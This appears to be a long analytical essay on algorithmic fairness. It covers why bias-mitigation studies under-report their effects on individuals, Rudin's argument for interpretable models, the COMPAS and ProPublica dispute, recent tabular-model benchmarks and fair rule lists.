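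Two of those techniques were class weighting and SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of a rare outcome. Researchers commonly use both to help a model detect rare outcomes, so some of the seven teams may not have been trying to make their models fairer. But a technique that changes how often a model predicts a disease can also change its error rates for men and women by different amounts. None of the 35 studies reported error rates by group.

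The 80% figure covers only English-language, peer-reviewed studies that used Dutch data or had an author at a Dutch institution, so it does not describe public health research in general. The reviewers ran two Google Scholar searches, which returned 1,270 and 670 results in order of relevance, and found all 35 studies in the first 100 abstracts of each. They also read the next 100 abstracts from the first search but found nothing more to include. The search terms named Amsterdam's university hospital and the Dutch public health institute, which would have favoured work connected with them. One person did the initial screening. Altamirano and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is not exhaustive and that the selection may be biased.

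Of the same 35 studies, 23 described their sampling and missing data in moderate or extensive detail, so their failure to report on fairness was not part of a general neglect of documentation.

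## Why does incomplete reporting persist?

Researchers seldom explain why they left something out, so most of the evidence about causes is indirect. The best-supported causes are research habits and the way people use fairness software. It is plausible that companies also stay silent for fear of lawsuits, but this is much harder to support.

### Research habits

Hort and colleagues recorded how researchers had tested their methods in the 324 publications (out of 341) that contained experiments. Their last search was in July 2022.

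| Practice | Share of the 324 publications |
|---|---|
| Used the Adult dataset | 77% |
| Used the COMPAS dataset | 51% |
| Used four datasets or fewer | 90% |
| Used only one fairness measure | 45% |
| Stated how many runs they made | 44% |

The publications used 81 existing datasets in total, 48 of them only once. They also used 109 fairness measures. The most common was the gap in selection rates, which appeared in 136 publications. Most publications considered just two groups.

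With one measure and two groups, a researcher can sum up an experiment in a pair of scores. Hort and colleagues sort the usual measures into six categories, and the measures in every category describe a single model or dataset. None compares the decision about a person before mitigation with the decision afterwards, so even a researcher who reported measures from all six categories could leave out who was affected.

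These habits persist because researchers want comparable results. Hort and colleagues advise testing new methods on at least the Adult and COMPAS datasets, which makes comparison with earlier work easy, but they also report criticisms of both. For example, Ding and colleagues object that results on Adult depend on the income cutoff, which is set at $50,000 but could be set elsewhere. Forty publications suggested more fairness measures as future work, but only eight suggested more datasets.

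Another proposed cause is that reviewers reward papers for beating earlier scores. The survey only partly supports this. Of the publications with pre-processing methods, 44% did not compare them with any other mitigation method. The share was 36% for in-processing and 31% for post-processing. If reviewers required new methods to beat existing ones, so many papers would probably not have been published without such a comparison. Comparisons with the original model were much more common (254 of 308 publications), but they require only one fairness score, measured before and after mitigation. Finding out what reviewers ask for would require studying their reports.

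These habits seem to have continued after the survey. *FAIR-CARE* (Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi, 2025) describes most evaluation frameworks as limited to a few fairness measures and mainly concerned with the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

### When the score replaces the aim

Researchers usually treat fairness as an optimisation problem, in which an algorithm must make as few errors as possible while keeping the gap between groups below some limit. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, object that a fairness measure may stop being a good guide once an algorithm optimises for it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure loses its value when it becomes a target.

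One of their examples is lending, where a loan benefits a borrower who can repay it and harms one who defaults. In the earlier example, only 40 of the 100 women would repay. If the bank reaches demographic parity by accepting 60 women instead of 30, at least 20 of them will default, compared with six under the original model. This gives a perfect fairness score, but at least 14 more women receive loans that harm them.

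Equalized odds avoids this problem only if the records are sound. Weerts and colleagues give the example of clerks who are more lenient with men about repayment deadlines, so that women's records show more late payments. A model could then have equal error rates when measured against the records and still treat women unfairly. Detecting this requires knowing how the bank collected the data, which a researcher who downloads a public dataset usually doesn't know.

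This is a good argument that a score can improve without achieving what the developer wanted, though a weaker explanation of poor reporting. Researchers may leave out other results because they have come to see the score as the goal, but Weerts and colleagues offer a moral analysis, which cannot establish researchers' motives.

### Toolkits and checklists

Fairness toolkits are software libraries that calculate fairness measures and apply mitigation methods. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) investigated how these toolkits affect the people who use them. The researchers interviewed 30 practitioners recruited between April and June 2022. Eleven already knew Fairlearn, nine knew AIF360, and ten had no practical experience with fairness methods.

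Every participant received a dataset and was asked to find out whether a hospital could predict which patients it would readmit within 30 days. The ten newcomers then took a tutorial on one of the toolkits and did a similar task about the use of medical services. The researchers could then compare the newcomers' approach before and after the tutorial.

Twelve of the 30 participants calculated every measure the toolkits offered without considering what it meant, and accepted a model once certain measures, often picked arbitrarily, reached certain values. Six of the ten newcomers did this, but only two of the 11 most experienced participants did. One participant said, "Fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox."

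The toolkits also did some good. Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not naturally think about fairness, but afterwards they discussed unfair predictions and compared measures. The choice of toolkit made no notable difference. Training seemed to matter more, since the ten participants who had learned about fairness from researchers or interdisciplinary teams all chose measures that suited the case.

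The participants were volunteers working on an invented assignment, and none had to publish anything. The interviews are therefore good evidence that people can mistake a list of scores for an assessment, but only indirect evidence of what they would report.

Participants also said that their organisations often set no requirements concerning harm, and that few had made clear who was responsible for it. Some looked into harms as volunteer work, and whoever had requested the model usually had the final say on using it. These accounts are self-reported, but they are direct evidence of weak incentives. A developer has little reason to spend time investigating which applicants lost out if nobody asks.

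### What open-source projects do

Public code shows what developers do outside interviews. In March 2025, *Fairness Set and Forgotten*, by Cannavale, Voria and colleagues, searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for projects that used any of seven fairness toolkits. Of the 1,096 repositories found, nearly half were academic material or code for repeating published experiments. Only 20 were distinct projects to build a model for practical use.

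In the latest versions of those 20 projects, 99 of the 106 toolkit calls measured bias and seven applied methods meant to reduce it. This ratio makes mitigation look rarer than it is, because a developer can apply a method with one call but may need several to measure the result. The number of projects is a fairer measure, and four of the 20 had used mitigation.

Mitigation code had a median life of 140 days, compared with about 620 days for measurement code. Cannavale and colleagues think developers were mostly experimenting with mitigation. However, they counted the life of code that was never removed up to the last change they analysed, so a short life may only mean a short project. Ten of the 20 projects started after mid-September 2024 and had their last change by 17 December, and two have what looks like a course code in their names, so much of the sample may be student work.

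Developers normally attach a short message to each change they make. Cannavale and colleagues examined 128 messages about changes to fairness code and found that developers seldom used them to explain why they had chosen a measure or a method. Later contributors would have trouble working out what the mitigation was for.

*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) studied 204 repositories that used any of 13 fairness libraries. Of these, 144 (about 71%) were for learning or exploration. The other 60 addressed practical problems such as credit approval, and none of them used a measure designed for individuals or for small subgroups.

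Das and colleagues write that developers generally check what a mitigation method has done by recalculating the fairness measures, but they support this with a single example and no count. In that example, a project about the use of force by London's Metropolitan Police, the developer applied reweighting and then measured the gap between ethnic groups in the reweighted training data. Reweighting sets that gap to zero by design, as in the earlier hiring example, so this check would succeed even if the retrained model's decisions were no fairer. Cannavale and colleagues did not count repeat measurements either, so neither study shows how often developers measure mitigation's effect on decisions.

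Lack of knowledge is probably one reason. Das and colleagues also analysed 4,212 messages in which users and developers of the libraries discussed problems. They found that users struggled to understand what fairness meant in a given context and how to validate the results of mitigation.

Poor maintenance may also discourage people from using the tools. Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, found that only 32% of 62 open-source fairness tools were still actively maintained in 2024. But poor maintenance can't explain why reports leave out the change set, because a developer who has both models' predictions can count the differences with a line or two of ordinary code.

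### Missing data and legal risk

Some organisations cannot report effects on groups because they do not know who belongs to which group. A bank that has never recorded its applicants' sex cannot calculate separate acceptance rates for men and women. Nine of the publications surveyed by Hort and colleagues mention access to protected attributes as a challenge.

Missing data on protected attributes is a real obstacle for organisations, but it explains very little of the incomplete reporting in published research, because the benchmark datasets Adult and COMPAS both record sex and race. It also only partly excuses a bank that has applied a mitigation method. Most methods need the protected attribute at some stage, so the bank probably has it for at least some people. Even without it, the bank could report how many decisions changed and in which direction.

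Organisations may also fear that recording a disparity will help someone sue them. An employer whose files show that it selects women at half the rate of men has documented a ratio far below the usual US minimum of 80%. A list of changed decisions could be even more damaging. In the recruitment example from Waller and colleagues, the list would identify the man who lost his interview place to a woman.

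Direct evidence for this fear is harder to find than the argument for it. The closest example in Balayn and colleagues' study is one participant's remark about methods that reverse some of a model's outputs. The participant thought it would be a problem for a company to admit publicly to using them and asked, "how would society react to it?" This is one person's worry about reputation, not liability, and it concerns disclosing the mitigation, whereas the legal argument begins with disclosing the disparity.

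The liability explanation is therefore best treated as a conjecture. Not reporting also carries legal risks, since a company accused of discrimination may want records showing that it looked for a problem and tried to fix it. Interviewing company lawyers would test the explanation better than interviewing developers. Fear of liability can hardly explain omissions in academic papers that use data from a 1994 census survey.

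### Do methods papers need to report so much?

Researchers can reply that critics expect too much of a methods paper, which is meant to show that a technique can work, not to make actual decisions such as who gets a loan. Conferences also limit the number of pages, and a paper on a new method may need to include a proof, a description of the algorithm and comparisons with other methods.

This defence holds for many omissions. A detailed profile of the people in the Adult data who lost a high-income prediction would have limited use, because the prediction did not affect them. Researchers also don't need to consult affected people or predict how applicants will respond to a new lending policy for every methods paper. Someone who deploys the method is much better placed to do these things.

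Waller and colleagues propose that researchers accompany each new method with answers to a checklist of questions about its practical use and legal compliance, which is more than most papers provide. A checklist could draw attention to problems that researchers now overlook, but the interviews by Balayn and colleagues suggest that some people would fill it in without much thought. That would be harder to do if the checklist asked for specific figures.

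Many of the missing figures take up hardly any space. Reporting the acceptance rates of two groups before and after mitigation takes four numbers, and adding the size of the change set and the share of changes for the worse takes two more. The BiasGuard paper, for example, reports how many decisions each method reversed. The number of runs is a single figure, yet 181 of the 324 publications left it out. Longer results can go in an appendix or alongside the code, and Hort and colleagues found code for 192 of the 341 publications.

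The defence also depends on what a paper claims. A paper that reports only that a method narrowed a gap on COMPAS can leave most questions about individuals to later work. But if it recommends the method to lenders, they need to know which way the decisions changed.

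## What does Cynthia Rudin argue, and how well does the COMPAS case support it?

A full report would show whose decisions a mitigation method changed, but not how the model reached them. Cynthia Rudin's remedy is the interpretable model, one simple enough in form for a person to follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the case in full. The argument, which appeared in a journal in 2019, has two premises and a conclusion:

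1. A post-hoc explanation (a separate account of what an opaque model appears to do) cannot be completely faithful to the model.
2. When the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age or number of past offences, an interpretable model can usually predict about as well as an opaque one.
3. High-stakes decisions, such as whether to grant bail or parole, should therefore use interpretable models, not opaque models with explanations attached.

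Rudin criticizes opaque models, whether they are secret or too complicated to understand, and the tools meant to explain them. Later authors, such as Krco and colleagues, extended this criticism to bias mitigation.

Rudin's argument depends mostly on whether an interpretable model can predict as accurately as an opaque one. If it can, there is little reason to prefer the opaque model, however good its explanations are. If the opaque model predicts better, someone has to weigh the added accuracy against the ability to check the predictions, and the flaws of explanations are only part of that decision. Rudin allows that some field might need an opaque model, but had not yet come across such a field in work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

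### How faithful can an explanation be?

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that reproduces most of what an opaque model does. If it reproduced everything, a bank could discard the opaque model and use the explanation instead. Any explanation simpler than the opaque model must therefore be wrong about some loan applicants. If the two models agree on 90% of applicants, the explanation is wrong about the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that nobody can trust either model.

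That conclusion is a little hasty, because the bank can run both models on any applicant and see where they disagree. A more serious problem is that the models can agree for different reasons. Suppose a model predicts arrests using only age and criminal history. If those two factors are correlated with race, an explanation that predicts arrests from race could match the model's output quite well. The explanation would then give race as the reason for a defendant's prediction, although the model never used race.

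The premise applies less well to counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have got the loan if you owed $1,000 less". Such a statement can be exactly true, and the bank can check it by running the altered application. Rudin objects that these explanations are not very useful. The smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person, and knowing it does not help a judge or loan officer consider facts outside the database.

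### A model with three rules

Rudin's best-known example of an interpretable model comes from a program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists). It produced this list from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
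- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list with the lowest score, which is the share of training cases the list gets wrong plus a fixed penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, a new rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. For example, three rules with a 35% error rate would score 0.38. Adding a fourth rule that reduced the error rate to 34.5% would raise the score to 0.385, so the program would keep the shorter list. CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most possible lists, because checking them all would take far too long. It found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

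The questionable predictions in this list are easy to see. It predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, but not for a woman of the same age with no record. For a woman with two prior offences, the prediction changes from "no arrest" to "arrest" on her 21st birthday. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, do not recommend using a nearly identical list, but they value it because people can criticise it instead of having to trust it.

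According to Rudin, the list has true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS, the commercial risk score that gave the benchmark dataset its name. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so a model that matches it may still be less accurate than the best machine learning models. Rudin also cites studies that test the accuracy premise more directly, in which standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending no better than interpretable ones.

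COMPAS is also an awkward example of a model too complex to understand. Rudin writes that its documentation suggests the model would be interpretable if its owner published it. The case is therefore evidence about the dangers of secrecy, and much weaker evidence about complex models such as neural networks.

### ProPublica's inference about race

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, citing two kinds of evidence. The first was a difference in error rates, as COMPAS gave high scores more often to black defendants who did not reoffend than to white defendants who did not. The second was a regression, a statistical model that ProPublica used to estimate how scores differed by race among people with similar ages, criminal histories and other characteristics. According to ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, black defendants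 were 45% more likely to get a higher score in this analysis.

In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe (now trading as equivant), the company behind COMPAS, rejected the finding of bias. The researchers Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel also concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016) that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown that COMPAS was biased.

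Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) made a different objection in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. To separate the effect of race from that of age, ProPublica had to assume how COMPAS scores depend on age, because the formula was secret. The final version of the paper says that ProPublica sorted people into three broad age groups and treated everyone in a group as the same age. The preprint (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) said instead that ProPublica assumed a linear effect, meaning that each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount, and summaries of the dispute often say the same.

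Using broad age groups can make an effect of age look like an effect of race. The median age at assessment in the Broward County data was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. If an age group includes both 19-year-olds and 24-year-olds, its black members may be younger on average than its white members. If COMPAS gives younger people higher scores, the regression will then attribute some of the effect of age to race.

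### Reconstructing a secret formula

The vendor's guide for practitioners gives an equation for the score that predicts violent reoffending. The equation adds weighted terms for education and employment, a history of violence, and failure to comply with the authorities, then subtracts a multiple of the person's age and a multiple of their age at first arrest. Rudin and colleagues used this equation to work out how the score should depend on age.

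1. Only the two age terms can lower a score. At any given age, the lowest possible score therefore belongs to someone whose first arrest is the current one and who has the lowest possible value on everything else.
2. If the data include such a person at most ages, the lowest score at each age shows the effect of age alone.
3. If the equation is correct, a plot of these lowest scores should form a straight line.

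The plot showed a curve. They estimate that the violent score falls by 0.205 points a year up to the age of about 22, by 0.070 a year from then until about 35, and by only 0.026 a year after 48. It drops by about 0.71 points between the ages of 19 and 24, but by 0.13 between 50 and 55. The decline in the score for general reoffending also slows with age, but less sharply.

The reconstruction depends on the researchers' assumptions that the formula adds up a separate term for each input and that only the terms for age can be negative. They also assume that the data include people with the lowest possible score at most ages, and that the lowest score at each age belongs to someone with no other risk factors. They had 15 of the 40 questionnaire items that feed into the two scores, but none of the 12 on education and work or the 10 on substance abuse. They fitted the curves to about 100 people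 for each score. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS know the true formula, so nobody else can verify the reconstruction.

Their assumption about the data is least convincing for the youngest defendants. Few 18-year-olds have finished their education and found a steady job. If no 18-year-old in the data had the lowest possible score for education and work, the lowest total at that age would be too high. A straight line would then look like a curve that is steepest among the young, which is the shape the researchers found.

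The vendor's reply makes the reconstruction more believable. Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe wrote that the guide gave an "informal description" and that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond its scope. In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues point out that the "informal description" is an equation, and they take the reply to mean that the real formula may transform age nonlinearly.

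### What does the reconstruction settle?

ProPublica's regression controls for age using three broad groups, which would not fully remove the effect of age even if the vendor's equation is correct and the score falls by the same amount with each year of age. The regression is therefore weak evidence that COMPAS treats black and white defendants of the same age differently, whether or not the reconstruction is right.

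Showing that race makes little difference is harder. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from each person's score and tested whether race helped predict the remainder. Adding race to a linear model of the general score reduced the typical error from 0.573 to 0.562, and the improvements in seven other tests were also small. The researchers suggest that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, after allowing for age and criminal history.

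But a small improvement in prediction can correspond to a noticeable difference between groups. If about half of the defendants are black, that improvement implies a gap of roughly 0.2 points between black defendants and others. On the researchers' own curve, being about four years younger raises the score of a person in their twenties by the same amount. The tests therefore cannot rule out a meaningful difference between black and other defendants with similar records. Such a difference would not show that COMPAS uses race, because it could come from the missing items on work, education and drug use.

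Rudin and colleagues also dispute ProPublica's evidence from error rates. They tested a one-rule model that predicts an arrest for anyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about ten percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants, and its false negative rate was about ten points higher for white defendants. A model can therefore produce the pattern that ProPublica objected to without using race. In their abstract, Rudin and colleagues call the age rule as "unfair" as COMPAS by this standard, but in the body of the paper they say that COMPAS seems to be more unfair.

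They add that ProPublica must have thought it acceptable for scores to depend on age and criminal history, since it controlled for both in the regression, but that doesn't follow. A journalist might control for age to find out whether race has a separate effect, and still think it unfair that a score based on age gives so many black defendants a false high-risk label.

### Why put transparency first?

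Rudin and colleagues give two reasons for putting transparency before other forms of fairness. One is that people can debate a model's fairness more easily when they know what the model does. Everyone can see why the age rule's error rates differ, so they can argue about whether courts should use age, whereas researchers spent years arguing about what was in the COMPAS formula.

Their other reason is that transparency is a kind of procedural fairness, meaning fairness in how an institution reaches a decision, whatever the outcome. They give the example of Glenn Rodríguez, who was refused parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He noticed the mistake on his form only afterwards. Because the formula was secret, he could not show that the mistake had affected his score, and a table of error rates for black and white prisoners would not have helped him do so.

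The frequency of such mistakes is less clear. Rudin calculates that if typists make an error in 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms with at least 130 items will contain one; for 130 items, the figure is 73%. But equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018) says that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs and do not affect the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violent score uses at most 26 of the questionnaire items. At the same 1% error rate, about 23% of forms would contain an error in those 26 items, and 3% would contain one in the three inputs to the CORELS list.

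The researchers also found people with long criminal records and very low scores. One person with 22 arrests and 40 charges had the lowest possible score for risk of violence. The researchers suspect mistakes in the data, but can't check without the formula. Publishing a formula doesn't prevent such mistakes, though. The researchers describe a California case in which someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple scoring system. The court released the defendant, who murdered a bystander before the trial.

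Sarah Desmarais, an invited commentator on the paper, thought COMPAS was getting too much attention, since it had obvious flaws and there were plenty of alternatives. In reply, Rudin and colleagues said the case for transparency might be obvious to experts on criminal justice but not to others. They complained that research on algorithmic fairness had grown largely out of ProPublica's article, and that "almost none of this literature considers model transparency or interpretability". They gave no count of papers to support this.

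### Replies from the vendor and other researchers

Jackson and Mendoza argued that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring process. Rudin and colleagues answered that defendants do not. In Wisconsin, pre-sentence reports had to warn courts that the vendor had refused to disclose how COMPAS weighs factors. Rudin and colleagues' answer is a good one on procedural fairness, because Rodríguez needed to see the formula himself.

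The vendor also accused the researchers of confusing complexity, interpretability and secrecy, noting that the search method behind CORELS is far from simple. The researchers replied that only the finished model has to be simple, because a person can check a short list of rules without knowing how the program found it. The accusation is stronger against their use of COMPAS. If COMPAS is a logistic regression with a small set of transformed inputs, as the vendor's reply indicated, its owner could solve most of the problem by publishing it. According to the rejoinder, the vendor was trying to make the model public under a patent.

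The vendor's criticism changed the analysis on one technical point. The researchers had originally concluded that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history. Jackson and Mendoza pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When the researchers repeated part of the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer pattern. They now think cleaner data might reveal how the score depends on criminal history.

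The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova agreed that transparency matters but argued in *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2020) that a simple, public formula is not enough, because algorithms inform criminal justice decisions but do not make them. A judge also has to decide how much risk is too much and what else should count, and no formula settles those questions. Rudin and colleagues reply that this is a reason to want interpretable models, because a judge who cannot see how many points a defendant received for age cannot sensibly adjust the score for other factors, such as a drug treatment programme.

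Chouldechova also argued that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to find in a simple model than in an opaque one. She cited studies of a healthcare algorithm and of commercial systems that classify faces by gender, in which researchers exposed unfairness with simple statistics. Rudin and colleagues disagree, and suggest that ProPublica would never have written its article if everyone had known that COMPAS was a simple function of age and criminal history.

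Chouldechova has the stronger case here. A public formula would have shown whether COMPAS used race, but not whether the data behind it were biased. The CORELS list, for example, predicts arrests. If the police arrest black people more often than white people for the same behaviour, the list will overestimate the risk for black defendants, and readers won't be able to tell from its three rules. They would have to compare arrests with a better measure of crime.

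She also suggested that simplicity and fairness may conflict, citing theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan in which simplifying a decision rule makes it less fair. The rejoinder answers that this work starts from one complex rule and approximates it. Many models are often about equally accurate, so a developer can look for one that is both simple and fair. Such a model may well exist, but this argument does not show that one exists for any particular dataset.

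Others were more supportive. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett, who directs the Wilson Center for Science and Justice, called the paper "wonderful" in a commentary extracted in the center's *Justice in Forensic Algorithms*. He also criticised the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision to allow the use of COMPAS because judges were free to disregard the score, pointing out that a judge knows no more than the defence about how COMPAS calculates it. Garrett and Desmarais had written an article with Rudin the year before, so their support is not entirely independent.

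### Are interpretable models as accurate now?

When Rudin wrote that complex models often had no significant advantage on structured data, the main ones were neural networks, random forests and boosted decision trees. Researchers have since developed tabular foundation models. Most of these are trained on a very large number of artificial tables and can then make predictions about a new table from its labelled rows, without further training.

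These models have changed the rankings quickly. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark that compares methods on 51 datasets, and a tuned neural network called RealMLP led its June 2025 leaderboard. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that RealMLP was 21st of 99 entries by the end of October 2026.

The table shows four of the October results for the 38 classification datasets. Elo ratings reflect how often one method beats another. A method with a 400-point lead is expected to win on ten out of every 11 datasets. The last column shows how much lower the error would be, on average, if the best of the 99 entries were used for each dataset.

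| Method | Type | Elo rating | Reduction in error with the best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | Foundation model | 1,929 | 4% |
| XGBoost, tuned | Boosted decision trees | 1,340 | 20% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine, tuned | Interpretable | 1,268 | 23% |
| Linear model, tuned | Interpretable | 1,027 | 33% |

An Explainable Boosting Machine adds up a separate curve for each input and for some pairs of inputs, so a person can see how much each one contributed to a prediction. It came close to XGBoost. Judging by their ratings, XGBoost would win on about 60% of datasets, and their errors were similar. This supports Rudin's claim about the opaque models of 2018. Even the linear model did about as well as an untuned random forest, whose rating the benchmark sets at 1,000.

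The claim holds up much less well against the newest models. LimiX-2 would be expected to beat the Explainable Boosting Machine on about 98% of datasets, and the averages suggest that its error is roughly a fifth lower. That is a substantial difference, although for yes-or-no predictions "error" here means how often a model ranks a negative case above a positive one, so a bank could not expect a fifth fewer bad loans. Foundation models were also well ahead of linear models on a second benchmark reported by Cheng and colleagues, which includes tests on later time periods.

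Some recent papers rate interpretable models more favourably because they compare them with older models. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls the Explainable Boosting Machine competitive with XGBoost and random forests, based on a benchmark in the documentation of the software that provides the Explainable Boosting Machine. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) uses XGBoost and a similar program, LightGBM, as its strong baselines.

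The leaderboard may also understate what interpretable models can do, because it includes only a few types and has no rule list like the one from CORELS. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven interpretable classification methods on 79 datasets and found no stable ranking, so a developer who tries several may do better than one who relies on a single type. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues also cite a study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, although that study concentrated on one family of models. Other researchers are trying to make the foundation models themselves interpretable, as in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026).

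Rudin's more basic objection to such comparisons is that a benchmark keeps the data fixed. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by reading its models, noticing problems in the data and correcting them. A benchmark cannot measure this benefit. However, a team could use an interpretable model to clean its data and then train an opaque model on the result, so the benefit does not show which model should make the final predictions.

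For predicting reoffending, the premise may still hold. The studies that Rudin and colleagues cite found no advantage for complex models, perhaps because reoffending depends so much on events that no database records. But those studies date from 2013 to 2019, before tabular foundation models were available. Someone would need to run the new models on the same data to find out whether the finding still holds.

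The change also affects two rules that Rudin suggested for high-stakes decisions. The first would forbid an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. A company selling a foundation model could now often avoid that rule by showing that its model is slightly more accurate. The second would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report the accuracy of the interpretable alternatives. This rule would still be useful, because a court could see how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a formula that defendants can check.

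## Would interpretable models or explained updates make mitigation visible?

People can see how an interpretable model reaches a decision, but the complaint about bias mitigation is that they can't see how the mitigated model differs from the original. Developers could make the mitigated model interpretable, do the same for the update that produced it, or train a separate model afterwards to describe whose decisions changed.

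### Rule lists with a fairness limit

In *Learning Fair Rule Lists*, Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues (2019) adapted CORELS, the program that produced the three-rule list for Broward County. Their version, FairCORELS, searches in the same way but accepts a list only if the gap between groups is below a limit the developer sets. FairCORELS needs the protected attribute during training to measure the gap, but the finished list does not use it.

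For the COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute, FairCORELS produced this list when it had no fairness limit:

- If the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict reoffending.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is a man aged 21 or 22, predict reoffending.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 18 to 20, predict reoffending.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences, predict reoffending.
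- Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

With a limit based on equalized odds, it produced a different one:

- If the defendant has no juvenile misdemeanours and exactly one prior offence, predict no reoffending.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has no juvenile crimes and is 26 to 45, predict no reoffending.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has no juvenile crimes and no prior offences, predict no reoffending.
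- Otherwise, predict reoffending.

The sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates fell from 21.7 points to 4.8, and accuracy fell from 68.1% to 59.1%. Because both lists are short, a reader can work out by hand which defendants get a different prediction. A 30-year-old with ten prior offences and no juvenile record goes from "reoffending" to "no reoffending", while a 50-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile record goes the other way. Few courts would accept these changes, which can't be seen from the two scores.

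This comparison works only because the old model is readable too. If the court had been using a secret formula or a neural network, the new list would not show whose predictions had changed. Even with both lists, someone has to run both models on the same people to find out how many defendants of each type there are and how many of them are black.

Aïvodji and colleagues also compared FairCORELS with a fairness-constrained logistic regression and with LAFTR, a neural network trained against an adversary. On Adult, with selection-rate gaps of five points or less, FairCORELS did better than the logistic regression and about as well as LAFTR. On COMPAS, LAFTR did best on selection rates, but only FairCORELS produced models with small gaps in true positive rates or in equalized odds.

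The comparison somewhat favours FairCORELS, because the researchers plotted each method's best results on the test data and FairCORELS had four search strategies to draw from. LAFTR was also a very small network, with eight hidden units in each of its parts. The experiment shows that fair rule lists can compete with a small network, but not how they compare with the opaque models of 2026.

### Choosing among simple models

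The best evidence on predicting reoffending comes from *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han, Rudin and colleagues, 2020), which used data from Broward County and Kentucky to predict six types of crime over six months and over two years. Opaque models were not significantly better than interpretable ones on any of these 12 problems.

The researchers also checked the fairness of two interpretable models in Kentucky, an Explainable Boosting Machine and a scoring system that adds up a few whole-number points. A given score meant about the same risk for black and white people, and for men and women, and the models ranked people in each of these groups about equally well. The results were less consistent for people whose race was recorded as "Other".

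But Wang and colleagues only measured the fairness of these models and did not mitigate their bias. They note that existing techniques for enforcing fairness generally transform the data or the model in ways people cannot interpret. Their results are therefore stronger evidence for interpretable models in general than for interpretable models that have undergone bias mitigation.

A developer can avoid such transformations by picking a fair model from the Rashomon set, the many simple models with nearly equal accuracy. The method in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) generates small decision trees in order, starting with the best, and can evaluate them for fairness. Langlade (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, finds the fairest and least fair models without listing all the others. Among scoring systems and decision diagrams (branching rules whose paths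 can rejoin), models within 1% of the best training accuracy ranged from strongly favouring a protected group to significantly disfavouring it.

That range supports Dai and colleagues' advice to search deliberately for fair models, although accuracy on training data may not carry over to new people. It also lets the developer use another criterion to choose a model. For example, a bank with 50 acceptable scoring systems could count how many current decisions each would change, and in which direction, before choosing one.

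Some developers compromise by using simple rules for some cases and an opaque model for the rest. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) raises the concern that one group may then get interpretable decisions more often than another.

### Hidden differences in treatment

A readable model that never uses an applicant's sex can still treat men and women differently through other inputs. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) examines methods that use the protected attribute during training but withhold it from the finished model. FairCORELS is such a method, as is adversarial training when the predictor does not receive the attribute.

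They demonstrate the problem with 2,000 simulated job applicants. The employer has always hired on experience alone, and men average 11 years of experience while women average five. Women also tend to have longer hair. A mitigation method nearly equalised men's and women's hiring rates by favouring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience, who would have been hired before, were rejected because their hair was short, and several less experienced men were hired because theirs was long.

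The same thing happened with about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers added bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They then trained a logistic regression with and without mitigation and tested both versions on half of the applicants. Mitigation turned 43 admissions into rejections. Although it was meant to help women, five of those rejected were women whose other attributes resembled those of male applicants.

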